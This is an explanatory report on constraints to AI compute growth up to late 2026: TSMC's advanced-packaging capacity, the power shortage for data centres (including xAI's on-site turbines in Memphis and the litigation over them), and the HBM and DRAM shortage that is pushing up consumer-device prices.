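TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the table's figures for 2023 to 2025 are outside estimates that Epoch AI collected from the chip news site SemiWiki and the market research firm TrendForce. The 2026 and 2027 figures are ranges between two press reports from October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* relays figures of over 130,000 and 200,000 from Taiwan's China Times. These are treated as year-end figures in the table, but neither report makes clear that they are.

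| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | about 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | about 1.9× |
| 2026 (expected) | 106,000–130,000 | 1.5–1.9× |
| 2027 (planned) | 200,000–227,000 | 1.5–2.1× |

TSMC had promised to double capacity in 2024, and it exceeded that target. It could expand quickly because in June 2023 it had opened a packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, that was larger than all its other packaging plants combined. SemiAnalysis estimated that the building had room for perhaps a million wafers a year across several kinds of packaging, so for a while TSMC only needed to add equipment. It could also use some idle equipment from a simpler type of packaging for phone chips, which shares steps such as plating and grinding with CoWoS.

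Packaging is also cheap compared with making wafers. In 2026 TSMC set aside 70 to 80 percent of its $60 to $64 billion capital budget for advanced wafer production and 10 to 20 percent, or roughly $6 to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

The new lines account for most of the growth in AI chip supply in 2025. Allowing for the eight weeks between packaging and shipment, the table's figures imply that the packaging capacity available for chips shipped in 2025 was about 2.2 times that of 2024. Chipmakers sold 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. If the lines were full in both years, each packaging wafer carried about 25 percent more compute in 2025, and extra wafers supplied nearly four fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

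### Epoch AI's study of 2025

Epoch AI's supply-chain study estimates how much of the world's advanced logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS capacity went to the four largest designers of AI chips in 2025. These are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. For each input, their share is

$$s = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,u_c}{S},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of chips of model $c$, $u_c$ is the amount of the input that each chip uses, and $S$ is the world's supply.

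The researchers took chip counts from Epoch AI's sales estimates. For Nvidia and AMD, they added chips and parts in inventory, since these had already used wafers and packaging. They calculated use per chip from die size, memory per chip, the number of packages that fit on a wafer, and the yield, meaning the fraction of units that work.

To estimate the supply of logic wafers, they divided TSMC's revenue from its 3 to 5 nm processes by the price of a wafer, then scaled up the result to include the tenth of production that TSMC doesn't control. For HBM they used Micron's statements about the size of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging they drew straight lines between the year-end estimates in the table, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers for chips produced in 2025. They shifted each supply period to match when the chips used that input, so the logic wafers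 counted for 2025 chips date from about September 2024 to August 2025.

Many of these inputs are guesses, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each uncertain quantity, such as a yield or a wafer price, had a triangular distribution with a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The simulation repeatedly drew a random value for each quantity and calculated the shares, which gave a median and a 90 percent interval. The four designers took over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and over 90 percent of HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of the advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

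The evidence of a shortage is stronger for packaging than for HBM. The study compares CoWoS use with capacity, so a share above 90 percent means the packaging lines were nearly full. It compares HBM use with total HBM sales, and since AI chips are almost the only product that needs HBM, that share would be high even in a glut. AI chips used 12 percent of advanced logic wafers, but that figure doesn't show how many of the other wafers TSMC could have moved to AI.

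The chip counts carry over any errors in Epoch AI's sales estimates, and the researchers had to estimate most die sizes and yields because chip designers and TSMC don't disclose them. For Nvidia and AMD, they also had to guess how much of the inventory belonged to AI chips and how far along the unfinished chips were. They left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, which probably makes the shares slightly too low.

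The largest uncertainty for packaging is probably the capacity estimate. If TSMC's true capacity were 20 percent higher, a 90 percent share would fall to 75 percent and the lines would no longer look full. The contrast with logic is much more certain, because only a sevenfold error could remove it. TSMC's own statements also support the finding of a packaging shortage. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese transcript of the October 2025 call, records TSMC saying that it was still working to narrow the gap between CoWoS supply and demand in 2026. TSMC also described wafer capacity for AI as tight, so an average for the whole year may hide a change towards the end of 2025.

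### Alternatives to TSMC's standard process

Some customers took their work to outside packagers, companies that assemble and test chips made by others. The best known are SPIL in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. Amkor had relevant experience, having packaged AMD's first graphics chips with HBM in 2015. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) says both have gained from orders that TSMC couldn't fill, but gives no volumes. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent, so their contribution was probably modest. In October 2026, the American foundry GlobalFoundries agreed to make interposers for TSMC under a five-year, $2 billion contract, but output isn't due to rise until the first half of 2028.

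TSMC also changed the design of CoWoS. The original version, CoWoS-S, uses one large silicon interposer, which is more likely to crack the larger it is. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of organic material, which is cheaper but allows fewer connections. SemiAnalysis believed AMD had planned to use CoWoS-R for the MI300 but had to return to silicon because the package warped and had problems with heat. CoWoS-L embeds small silicon bridges in the organic layers to connect the dies, which allows larger packages than a single silicon interposer can support.

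Larger packages hold more compute but use up packaging wafers faster. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for at most 16 interposers of five reticles each, and fewer in practice because rectangles leave unused space at the wafer's round edge. In October 2026 Wei said that TSMC had packages of this size in production and that no one else could do the same, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. TSMC plans packages of 14 reticles, and at most five of those would fit on a wafer.

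Panel-level packaging reduces this waste by replacing the round wafer with a rectangular panel. TSMC is developing a version called CoPoS to hold down costs (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). In July 2026 Wei said that a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, probably the same project, needed about another year to mature. It therefore did not ease the shortage of 2023 to 2025 and can't help much before the second half of 2027.

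Intel's EMIB, short for Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge, is the most serious rival to CoWoS. To save silicon, Intel replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the package substrate only where two dies need a dense connection. A newer version, EMIB-T, also runs power up through the bridges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps*. Intel has made EMIB in volume since 2017, mostly for its own products.

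So far, though, Intel has only taken orders to package customers' AI accelerators with EMIB-T. Google reportedly chose it over CoWoS-L for its ninth-generation TPU (Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*) and booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). In November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, but it gave no volumes or dates. Hardwareluxx's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T* reports that the first customers have finished their designs and that Intel plans to raise production in 2027, four years after the shortage began. Intel will spend about $2.7 billion in 2027 and 2028 equipping a packaging plant in Penang, Malaysia, according to World Journal's *英特爾先進封裝報捷 完成首家客戶的設計定案 助明年擴產*.

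Much of that delay comes from chip design. According to TrendForce, designers settle most of a chip's design one to three years before production, so a company that was short of CoWoS in 2024 couldn't simply send the same chip to Intel. Switching is also risky. Intel says that EMIB-T meets its yield targets, but it hasn't published the yields. In October 2026 an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would rescue customers who chose Intel and then couldn't get enough supply, and Wei hinted that it would.

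### Packaging in late 2026

Packaging was still short three years after TSMC predicted relief. In July 2026 Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had a reason to emphasize strong demand, but he also welcomed Intel's capacity because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS remained in short supply in September. According to the October press reports, TSMC is considering a price rise of 10 to 20 percent, which the company hasn't confirmed.

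Adding packaging capacity has become harder. Packaging equipment used to arrive in three to six months but now takes as long as eight, according to Tom's Hardware, and TSMC has stopped bargaining over prices so that its tools arrive on time. Testing is also a growing problem. Nvidia's Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the H100's generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, so the same test equipment handles fewer chips.

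Patel's view that packaging caught up within a couple of years seems to conflict with Wei's statement, but they may partly be describing different customers. TrendForce says that Nvidia reserved large amounts of wafers, packaging and materials early, while Google was slower to secure critical components and its growth suffered. So packaging could be a minor problem for Nvidia while still limiting Google.

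TSMC raised its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, faster than it had promised, but demand also grew, so the relief it had forecast did not come. On the figures in the table, capacity for each year's chips will rise only 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold in both 2026 and 2027. To keep sales of compute growing 2.5-fold, designers would need to fit about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute on each packaging wafer every year, compared with 1.25 times in 2025. Faster chips may make that possible, but it would leave little spare capacity for the orders that TSMC is already turning away. TrendForce expects the shortage to begin easing slightly by 2027, while EconoTimes, a weaker source, expects pressure through 2028 (*Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*).

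## The shortage of electric power for data centres

Once TSMC began packaging more accelerators, buyers needed data centres with enough electricity to run them. By 2024 American utilities were taking years to connect large new sites to the grid, and many observers named power as the main limit on AI compute. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, built its policy proposals around the problem, and *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, in Works in Progress, called electricity the primary bottleneck. In late 2025 Tom's Hardware suggested that the greatest threat to new data centres in 2026 might be a shortage of jet engines, which developers were turning into generators.

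The installed stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, despite fears that a shortage of power would stall its growth. Epoch AI finds that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The power shortage is therefore the main precedent for the view that someone will find a way around the next bottleneck too.

### Why the grid is slow

Supply and demand on a grid must match almost exactly every second. Before a utility connects a large customer or a new power plant, its engineers have to study whether the connection would destabilise the grid. These studies take time, and many of the requests in the queue are for data centres that will never be built, because developers ask several utilities to power the same project. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a SemiAnalysis study (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), reports that the utility AEP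 had 35 gigawatts of requests in Ohio in mid-2024, 68 percent of it from developers who didn't control the land. The study puts total requests to American utilities at about a terawatt, roughly the size of the whole US grid.

Utilities also miss their own dates for supplying power. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a utility promises 500 megawatts for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner.

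New power plants also have to wait in a queue. The median wait from application to operation is more than five years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data cited by the law firm Foley & Lardner, and most applicants never build anything. The most efficient gas plants, called combined-cycle plants, use a turbine's exhaust heat to make steam that drives a second turbine. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most of the large turbines these plants need. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, estimated in 2026 that a newly ordered turbine would not start running until 2031 on average.

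Turbine makers have been slow to expand because they remember earlier busts. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, just before the market collapsed, and now plans to reach only 24 gigawatts a year. The blades are another obstacle, since they have to withstand extreme heat and only four Western firms make them. Pandey and colleagues think these firms are reluctant to invest because they would lose the most if AI demand collapsed.

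A data centre takes one or two years to build, so a developer who joined the grid queue in 2024 could expect to finish the building long before the power arrived. Most of the large sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush.

### Generating power on site

The main workaround is to build a power plant next to the data centre. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power, because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Many developers run on their own generators until they get a grid connection, then keep the generators as backup.

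Nearly all of these plants burn or convert natural gas. An aeroderivative turbine is essentially a jet engine mounted on the ground, while an industrial turbine is simpler and built for stationary use. Reciprocating engines work like car engines but can be more than 14 metres long. Fuel cells produce electricity through a chemical reaction without burning the gas, so they emit much less air pollution and usually get permits more easily. The table compares them with a large combined-cycle plant, using figures from late 2025 and 2026.

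| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for equipment | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | weeks |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | weeks, or up to 10 months for larger engines |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | varies | weeks |
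| Large combined-cycle plant | hundreds of MW | about $1,500 | 3–4 years | about 2 years |

An on-site power plant needs its own spare generators to be reliable. In Shackelford County, Texas, a campus for OpenAI with 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment will have 2.3 gigawatts of engines. Part of the extra capacity runs the cooling, and 10 to 17 percent covers breakdowns and maintenance.

### Colossus

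Elon Musk's company xAI began building its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in spring 2024, in an idle appliance factory near a gas pipeline. New turbines would have taken too long to arrive, so xAI rented 16-megawatt turbines, small enough to move by truck, from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. It also used 34 truck-mounted engine systems from VoltaGrid.

Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100 equivalents at xAI's Memphis site to early September 2024 and the second 100,000 to February 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with overheads, so the first phase needed about 140 megawatts, the output of nine of the rented turbines. De Chant (2025) reports in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* that the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, later counted as many as 35 generators with a total capacity of 421 megawatts.

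The chips' sudden changes in power use made them difficult to run on turbines. Thousands of GPUs training one model start and stop calculating together, and at Colossus 1 the load jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*).

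The turbines also had no air-pollution permits. In August 2024 the county health department said they didn't need any, according to Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, this contradicted longstanding federal policy, and thermal images released in April 2025 showed more than 30 turbines running without permits. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, about 240 megawatts, and the permit expires in January 2027. Images still showed 24 turbines on the site, according to Belanger's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (2025). Colossus 1 has since connected to the grid and keeps its generators as backup.

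xAI repeated the approach on a larger scale at Colossus 2. It bought a Memphis warehouse in March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling in place by late August, which SemiAnalysis says took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at their site. The warehouse is a few hundred metres from Mississippi, and xAI put its generators across the state line in Southaven. Mississippi let trailer-mounted turbines run there for up to 12 months as "temporary" units without an air permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, but about 20 turbines were already running by then, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

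The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. In its complaint, it counts 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts and estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the 250 tons above which federal rules require a full review. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). That is about $45 million for a full year, whereas a few hundred megawatts of AI computing earns billions of dollars a year, so fines of this size would hardly deter a developer.

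The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's Colossus 2 turbines, arguing that the military relies on xAI's models. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's argument that the turbines are exempt because they are mobile. She had not yet decided whether to halt them while the case continues, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. xAI built quickly partly because it ran turbines before regulators had approved them, and a ruling against it would make it harder for other developers to do the same.

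### Why expensive power is bearable

Developers can afford inefficient generators because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Patel puts the full cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, and says that doubling the price of power would raise it to $1.50. Electricity therefore costs about 10 cents an hour. Since an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including overheads, that implies a price of about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and electricity's share of the total is

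$$\frac{1.4\ \text{kW} \times \$0.07\ \text{per kWh}}{\$1.40\ \text{per hour}} = 7\%.$$

Even if the price of power tripled, an H100 would cost $1.60 an hour, an increase of 14 percent. Patel had seen AI companies pay up to $2.40 an hour to rent one.

Expensive generating equipment also adds little to the cost of compute. A fuel cell plant at $3,500 per kilowatt costs $2,000 more per kilowatt than a combined-cycle plant. That adds $2,800 per H100, or about 6 cents an hour over five years.

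Waiting for a grid connection costs much more than building an on-site power plant. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a company renting out AI chips earns $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 200-megawatt site six months earlier brings in at least $1 billion. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an on-site plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment and say that an AI developer can earn this back in 20 days. That assumes annual revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt, far more than developers earn on average. In March 2026, Patel estimated that Anthropic had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion early that month, or $8 to $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate the plant would cost six to seven and a half months of revenue, which is still much less than a developer would lose by waiting years for the grid.

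AI companies could also choose from many suppliers of generating equipment, whereas EUV machines have only one supplier. In December 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers that had each won more than 400 megawatts of American data-centre orders for on-site gas generation. By September 2026 it counted 22 with orders of several hundred megawatts. Wärtsilä sells data centres the same kind of engines that power cruise ships, ProEnergy rebuilds engine cores from Boeing 747s, and Boom Supersonic is adapting the engine it designed for a supersonic airliner. Piston engines run cooler than turbines, so they need much less of the metal alloys whose scarcity has slowed turbine production. These alternatives burn more fuel or cost more than a combined-cycle plant, but they produce the same electricity.

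Some buyers also accept less reliable power. Data centres traditionally aimed to have power 99.999 percent of the time, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centres aim for only 99 percent and have no backup generators. The lower target makes an on-site plant cheaper, since reliability is one of the main reasons on-site power costs more than grid power.

### Power in 2026

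Patel argued in March 2026 that the United States can add as much power as AI needs this decade. He expects on-site generation to supply about half of the new data-centre capacity by 2030, and he thinks the existing grid could supply more power too. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest day of the year, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Patel says data centres could use about 20 percent of the grid's capacity, or roughly 200 gigawatts, if batteries or rarely used gas plants covered the peaks, though he concedes that the regulation would be difficult. Epoch AI also argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

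Most of the on-site plants haven't been built yet. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for AI data centres, but expect only about 3 gigawatts of American computing capacity to run on on-site power by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis expects about 21 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in the US this year, so on-site power can account for at most a seventh of it. The grid has supplied most of the growth so far, largely through connections that developers secured before the rush. A few sites have got on-site generation working quickly, but it hasn't yet replaced the grid on a large scale.

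Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the American grid will run out of spare capacity by 2027 and that on-site plants will power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. Those plants also face delays, as Oracle's Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, has shown. Its developer first proposed two turbine plants, each with emissions just below the 250-ton limit. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew the plans in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92 percent. The state's supreme court then paused the permit process in August. The gas pipeline missed its deadline that month and still had no approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the site to reach full power only in mid-2028.

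Estimates of how many projects such delays affect differ widely. According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that between a third and a half of the US data centres planned for 2026 would probably be late or cancelled, and that only 5 of the planned 12 to 16 gigawatts were under construction. The magazine named the turbine shortage as a leading cause. SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual buildings, rejects the claim that developers have cancelled half of this year's capacity. But it agrees that large turbines are scarce, with the first free delivery slots now after 2030. One buyer paid 16 percent over the original price for someone else's place in the queue. Part of the scarcity comes from companies that have reserved turbines speculatively, without a data centre to put them in.

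The shortage of workers may be harder to work around than the shortage of turbines. SemiAnalysis estimates that the US data-centre industry will be 288,000 workers short in 2027, and piston engines need electricians whom the data centres also need. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint". He expects companies to get around it by building more of each data centre in Asian factories and shipping it in large finished sections. SemiAnalysis estimates that moving the electrical and mechanical work into factories cuts on-site labour by about 63 percent.

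## The memory shortage

By late 2025 the three main memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, could no longer meet demand for HBM or ordinary DRAM. A year later the prices of some memory chips had risen tenfold, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. AI companies have kept receiving memory largely because the makers moved capacity away from phones, PCs and games consoles. Consumers pay for this, and the makers have limited capacity left to move.

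### Why AI chips need fast memory

To write a token, an accelerator has to read the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. It also has to read the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far that saves the model from reprocessing everything at each step. This data enters the logic die through its edges. Memory usually takes up the left and right edges, and connections to other chips take up the top and bottom, so little edge is left.

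Patel compares how much data different kinds of memory can deliver through the same length of edge. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation, takes up 11 to 13 mm. It sends 2,048 bits at once, about 10 billion times a second, so with eight bits to a byte its bandwidth is

$$\frac{2048 \times 10 \times 10^9}{8} \approx 2.5\ \text{terabytes per second}.$$

In the same space, DDR5 sends 64 or 128 bits at once, up to 8 billion times a second, which gives 0.064 to 0.128 terabytes per second. HBM4 is therefore 20 to 40 times faster. Even at the higher DDR5 figure, a chip would need about 260 mm of edge to match one HBM4 stack, but the largest die a lithography machine can print in one piece has a perimeter of 118 mm.

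Adding more DDR5 doesn't solve the problem, because the chip still has to read it. Suppose a chip serves $B$ users at once and writes one token for each of them at every step. The step takes

$$t = \max\left(\frac{W + BK}{M},\ \frac{BF}{C}\right),$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights, $K$ the size of each user's cache and $M$ the memory bandwidth. $F$ is the number of operations per token and $C$ the number that the chip can do per second. The chip reads the weights once per step for all users, but it has to read a separate cache for each of them.

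A hypothetical model has 100 GB of weights and serves 40 users, each with a long document that takes up 5 GB of cache. The chip has to read 300 GB per step. With eight HBM4 stacks, each step takes 15 milliseconds and total output is about 2,700 tokens a second. With DDR5 along the same chip edge, a step takes 0.3 seconds and output is about 130 tokens a second. Quadrupling the DDR5 memory makes room for 220 users, but each step then takes 1.2 seconds and output rises only to about 180 tokens a second. This example shows why Patel says bandwidth matters more than capacity. The chip's calculating units sit idle for most of each step.

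### Why HBM takes so much of a wafer

HBM is made of ordinary DRAM cells but uses much more silicon per bit. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra gave a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5", meaning that the wafer area used for one bit of HBM could make three bits of DDR5. Patel's interviewer put the ratio at three to four. Micron says it rises with each generation of HBM, and by June 2026 the company described it as more than three, according to S&P Global (2026).

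Part of the reason is that HBM chips use some of their area for the vertical connections that run through the stack and the circuits for the stack's very wide interface. Makers also lose chips during stacking. If each of the 12 chips in a stack has a 98 percent chance of surviving, only 78 percent of stacks will work ($0.98^{12}$), and one failure can waste the other 11 chips.

HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The area used for the 80 GB of HBM in an H100 could instead make 240 to 320 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for about 20 to 27 phones with 12 GB each.

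### How the shortage built up

The shortage began with a glut, when prices were so low that, according to Patel, memory makers stopped building new fabs. SK Hynix lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*. Demand for HBM was already taking off, and SK Hynix's HBM has been sold out since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025), which put HBM at only about 20 percent of the company's DRAM shipments in October 2025. If that share refers to bits, and HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, then HBM was using more than 40 percent of the company's DRAM wafers.

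AI models also began to work with much longer texts, which need larger caches. Patel says it took about a year for this demand to show up in memory prices, and another three to six months for memory makers to start building fabs.

By October 2025 the shortage had spread beyond HBM. SK Hynix said its ordinary DRAM and its NAND, the flash memory used for storage, were also "virtually sold out" through 2026 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025). In December Micron expected limited supply to hold growth in the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to about 20 percent in 2026.

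DRAM prices then rose from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, Patel said in March 2026. Micron's DRAM revenue grew 67 percent in one quarter, according to Fortune (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 57 percent in the quarter that ended in November 2025. It reached 87 percent in the quarter that ended in early September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80 percent of revenue in the third quarter (SK Hynix, 2026).

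On its October call, SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM volumes through 2029 were "effectively sold out", counting both signed agreements and demand it was still discussing with customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. The signed agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The most quoted figure from that autumn, that the company has sold all its output of both through 2029, includes the demand still under discussion.

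SK Hynix also said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, as 이 reported in *SK하이닉스, 'AI 고점론' 실적으로 깼다*. The company has almost half of the HBM market, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026), so these requests are a meaningful signal of demand, though double ordering could have inflated them. Samsung said only that it had sold all its HBM for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026).

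### Contracts and new factories

Memory buyers used to rely on informal promises for long-term supply. They now sign contracts of up to five years and prepay 25 to 30 percent of the cost, according to Peter Lee, a Citi analyst quoted by the Hindustan Times. Micron's figures are slightly lower, at a little over a fifth. In June 2026 its customers had committed $22 billion, including about $18 billion in cash deposits, against contracts worth at least $100 billion, according to S&P Global. By the end of September they had committed $32 billion against contracts worth about $150 billion, according to The Business Times' *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*.

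Micron said on its June call that its agreements are "take-or-pay", so customers must pay for the agreed volumes whether or not they need them. Agreements with customers in the car industry generally last three years, and the others typically run until the end of 2030. The largest generally cap prices for existing products at the market level of the second quarter of 2026 and set a minimum price. The first 16 agreements covered about 20 percent of Micron's DRAM volume, and the company wants such contracts to provide about half of its revenue or more. SK Hynix has signed 14 customers, typically for five years, with prices that can move within an agreed range. Samsung has signed 10 and aims to have contracts covering 60 to 70 percent of its capacity by 2030.

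These commitments don't produce memory any sooner. Mehrotra blamed long construction times, a lack of skilled workers, permits and energy infrastructure. Patel said in March that memory makers had nowhere to put new equipment, because a fab takes two years to build and they had started so few. The table lists the main projects as the companies described them.

| Maker | Project | Expected output |
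|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, South Korea, first phase | full operation in 2027 |
| Micron | first Idaho fab | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | fab in Tongluo, Taiwan | meaningful shipments by 2028 |
| Micron | second Idaho fab | operational by the end of 2028 |
| Micron | New York | 2030 and later |

Micron saved some time by buying the Tongluo site instead of building from scratch, according to PC Gamer's *The memory crisis certainly isn't ending soon*. But Manish Bhatia, Micron's president, says even a finished fab needs several quarters to raise its output.

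The research firm Counterpoint expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow 50 percent from 2026 to 2028, or about 22 percent a year. Micron similarly expects shipments of DRAM and NAND to grow by a low-to-mid-20s percentage in each of the next two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*. By comparison, sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

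### Taking memory from phones and PCs

Much of the gap between those growth rates has to be filled by moving memory to AI from other uses. Patel estimated in March 2026 that consumer devices still took more than half of all memory. Suppose they take 50 percent of DRAM capacity in 2026, AI takes 20 percent, and ordinary servers, cars and everything else take 30 percent. If total capacity then grows by half by 2028 and AI gets all of the increase, AI's supply grows 3.5-fold in two years. If consumer devices also give up half of their 2026 capacity to AI, AI's supply grows 4.75-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year.

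That still falls short of 2.5-fold a year, unless newer chips need less memory for each unit of compute. AI's starting share is uncertain, and if it were 15 percent, the same cuts would be almost enough. In either case, the makers can take this memory from consumers only once.

Memory makers are already putting AI and data-centre customers first. In late 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand, to concentrate on those customers (Jacobs, *Micron CEO expects memory shortages to stretch beyond 2027*). In its most recent quarter, Micron's consumer-device memory business was its only unit to ship less than before, but it still made an 88 percent margin (Tom's Hardware, *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*). Samsung plans to prioritise HBM, server DRAM and data storage drives (Mathur, 2026, *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost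 concerns*). Suppliers are also converting factory space from NAND to DRAM, which makes storage scarcer.

Patel calculated that 12 GB of DRAM for an iPhone cost Apple $36 to $48 at $3 to $4 a gigabyte, and costs $144 at $12 a gigabyte, roughly $100 more. He thought more expensive flash storage would bring Apple's added cost to about $150, and that buyers might pay $250 more. The iPhone 18 Pro's starting price was only $100 higher than the previous year's. Apple may have accepted a lower margin, or it may have had protection from supply contracts, which Patel says last between three months and a year.

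Makers of cheap phones are less able to absorb higher memory prices. At the same prices, 6 GB of DRAM goes from about $21 to $72. The extra $50 is a quarter of the price of a $200 phone, compared with a tenth for an extra $100 on a $1,000 phone. Patel's analysts in Asia reported that Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their low-end and mid-range volumes. Patel projected that worldwide phone sales could fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

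Micron's forecast from the same month was much milder, with phone and PC sales each falling by a low double-digit percentage in 2026. Micron sells to the phone makers and can see their orders, so its figure deserves more weight for 2026, though it had a reason to play down the damage to its other customers. The drop in phone sales also frees proportionally less memory, because most of the lost sales are of cheap phones, which contain less of it.

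Other devices have become more expensive too. The Hindustan Times reports that Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, that an Xbox costs 33 percent more than a year ago, and that Amazon's Echo Dot speaker costs 60 percent more. Motorola's latest Edge phone has half the storage of the previous model and costs $50 more. Samsung has both gained and lost from the shortage. Its chip division made 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, while higher memory costs helped push its phone business to a loss of 800 billion won.

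Small companies have had trouble getting memory at any price. W5 Technologies, an Arizona maker of military communications equipment, ordered servers for a defence contract and was told they were on the way, but days later the supplier sent them to a more important customer. A client of Seraph, a Las Vegas consulting firm, paid up to 40 times its budgeted price for one component.

AI buyers win the competition for memory because they earn more from it and will commit for longer. Patel estimated that about 30 percent of the big technology companies' $600 billion of capital spending in 2026 would go to memory, including Nvidia's markup on the memory it resells.

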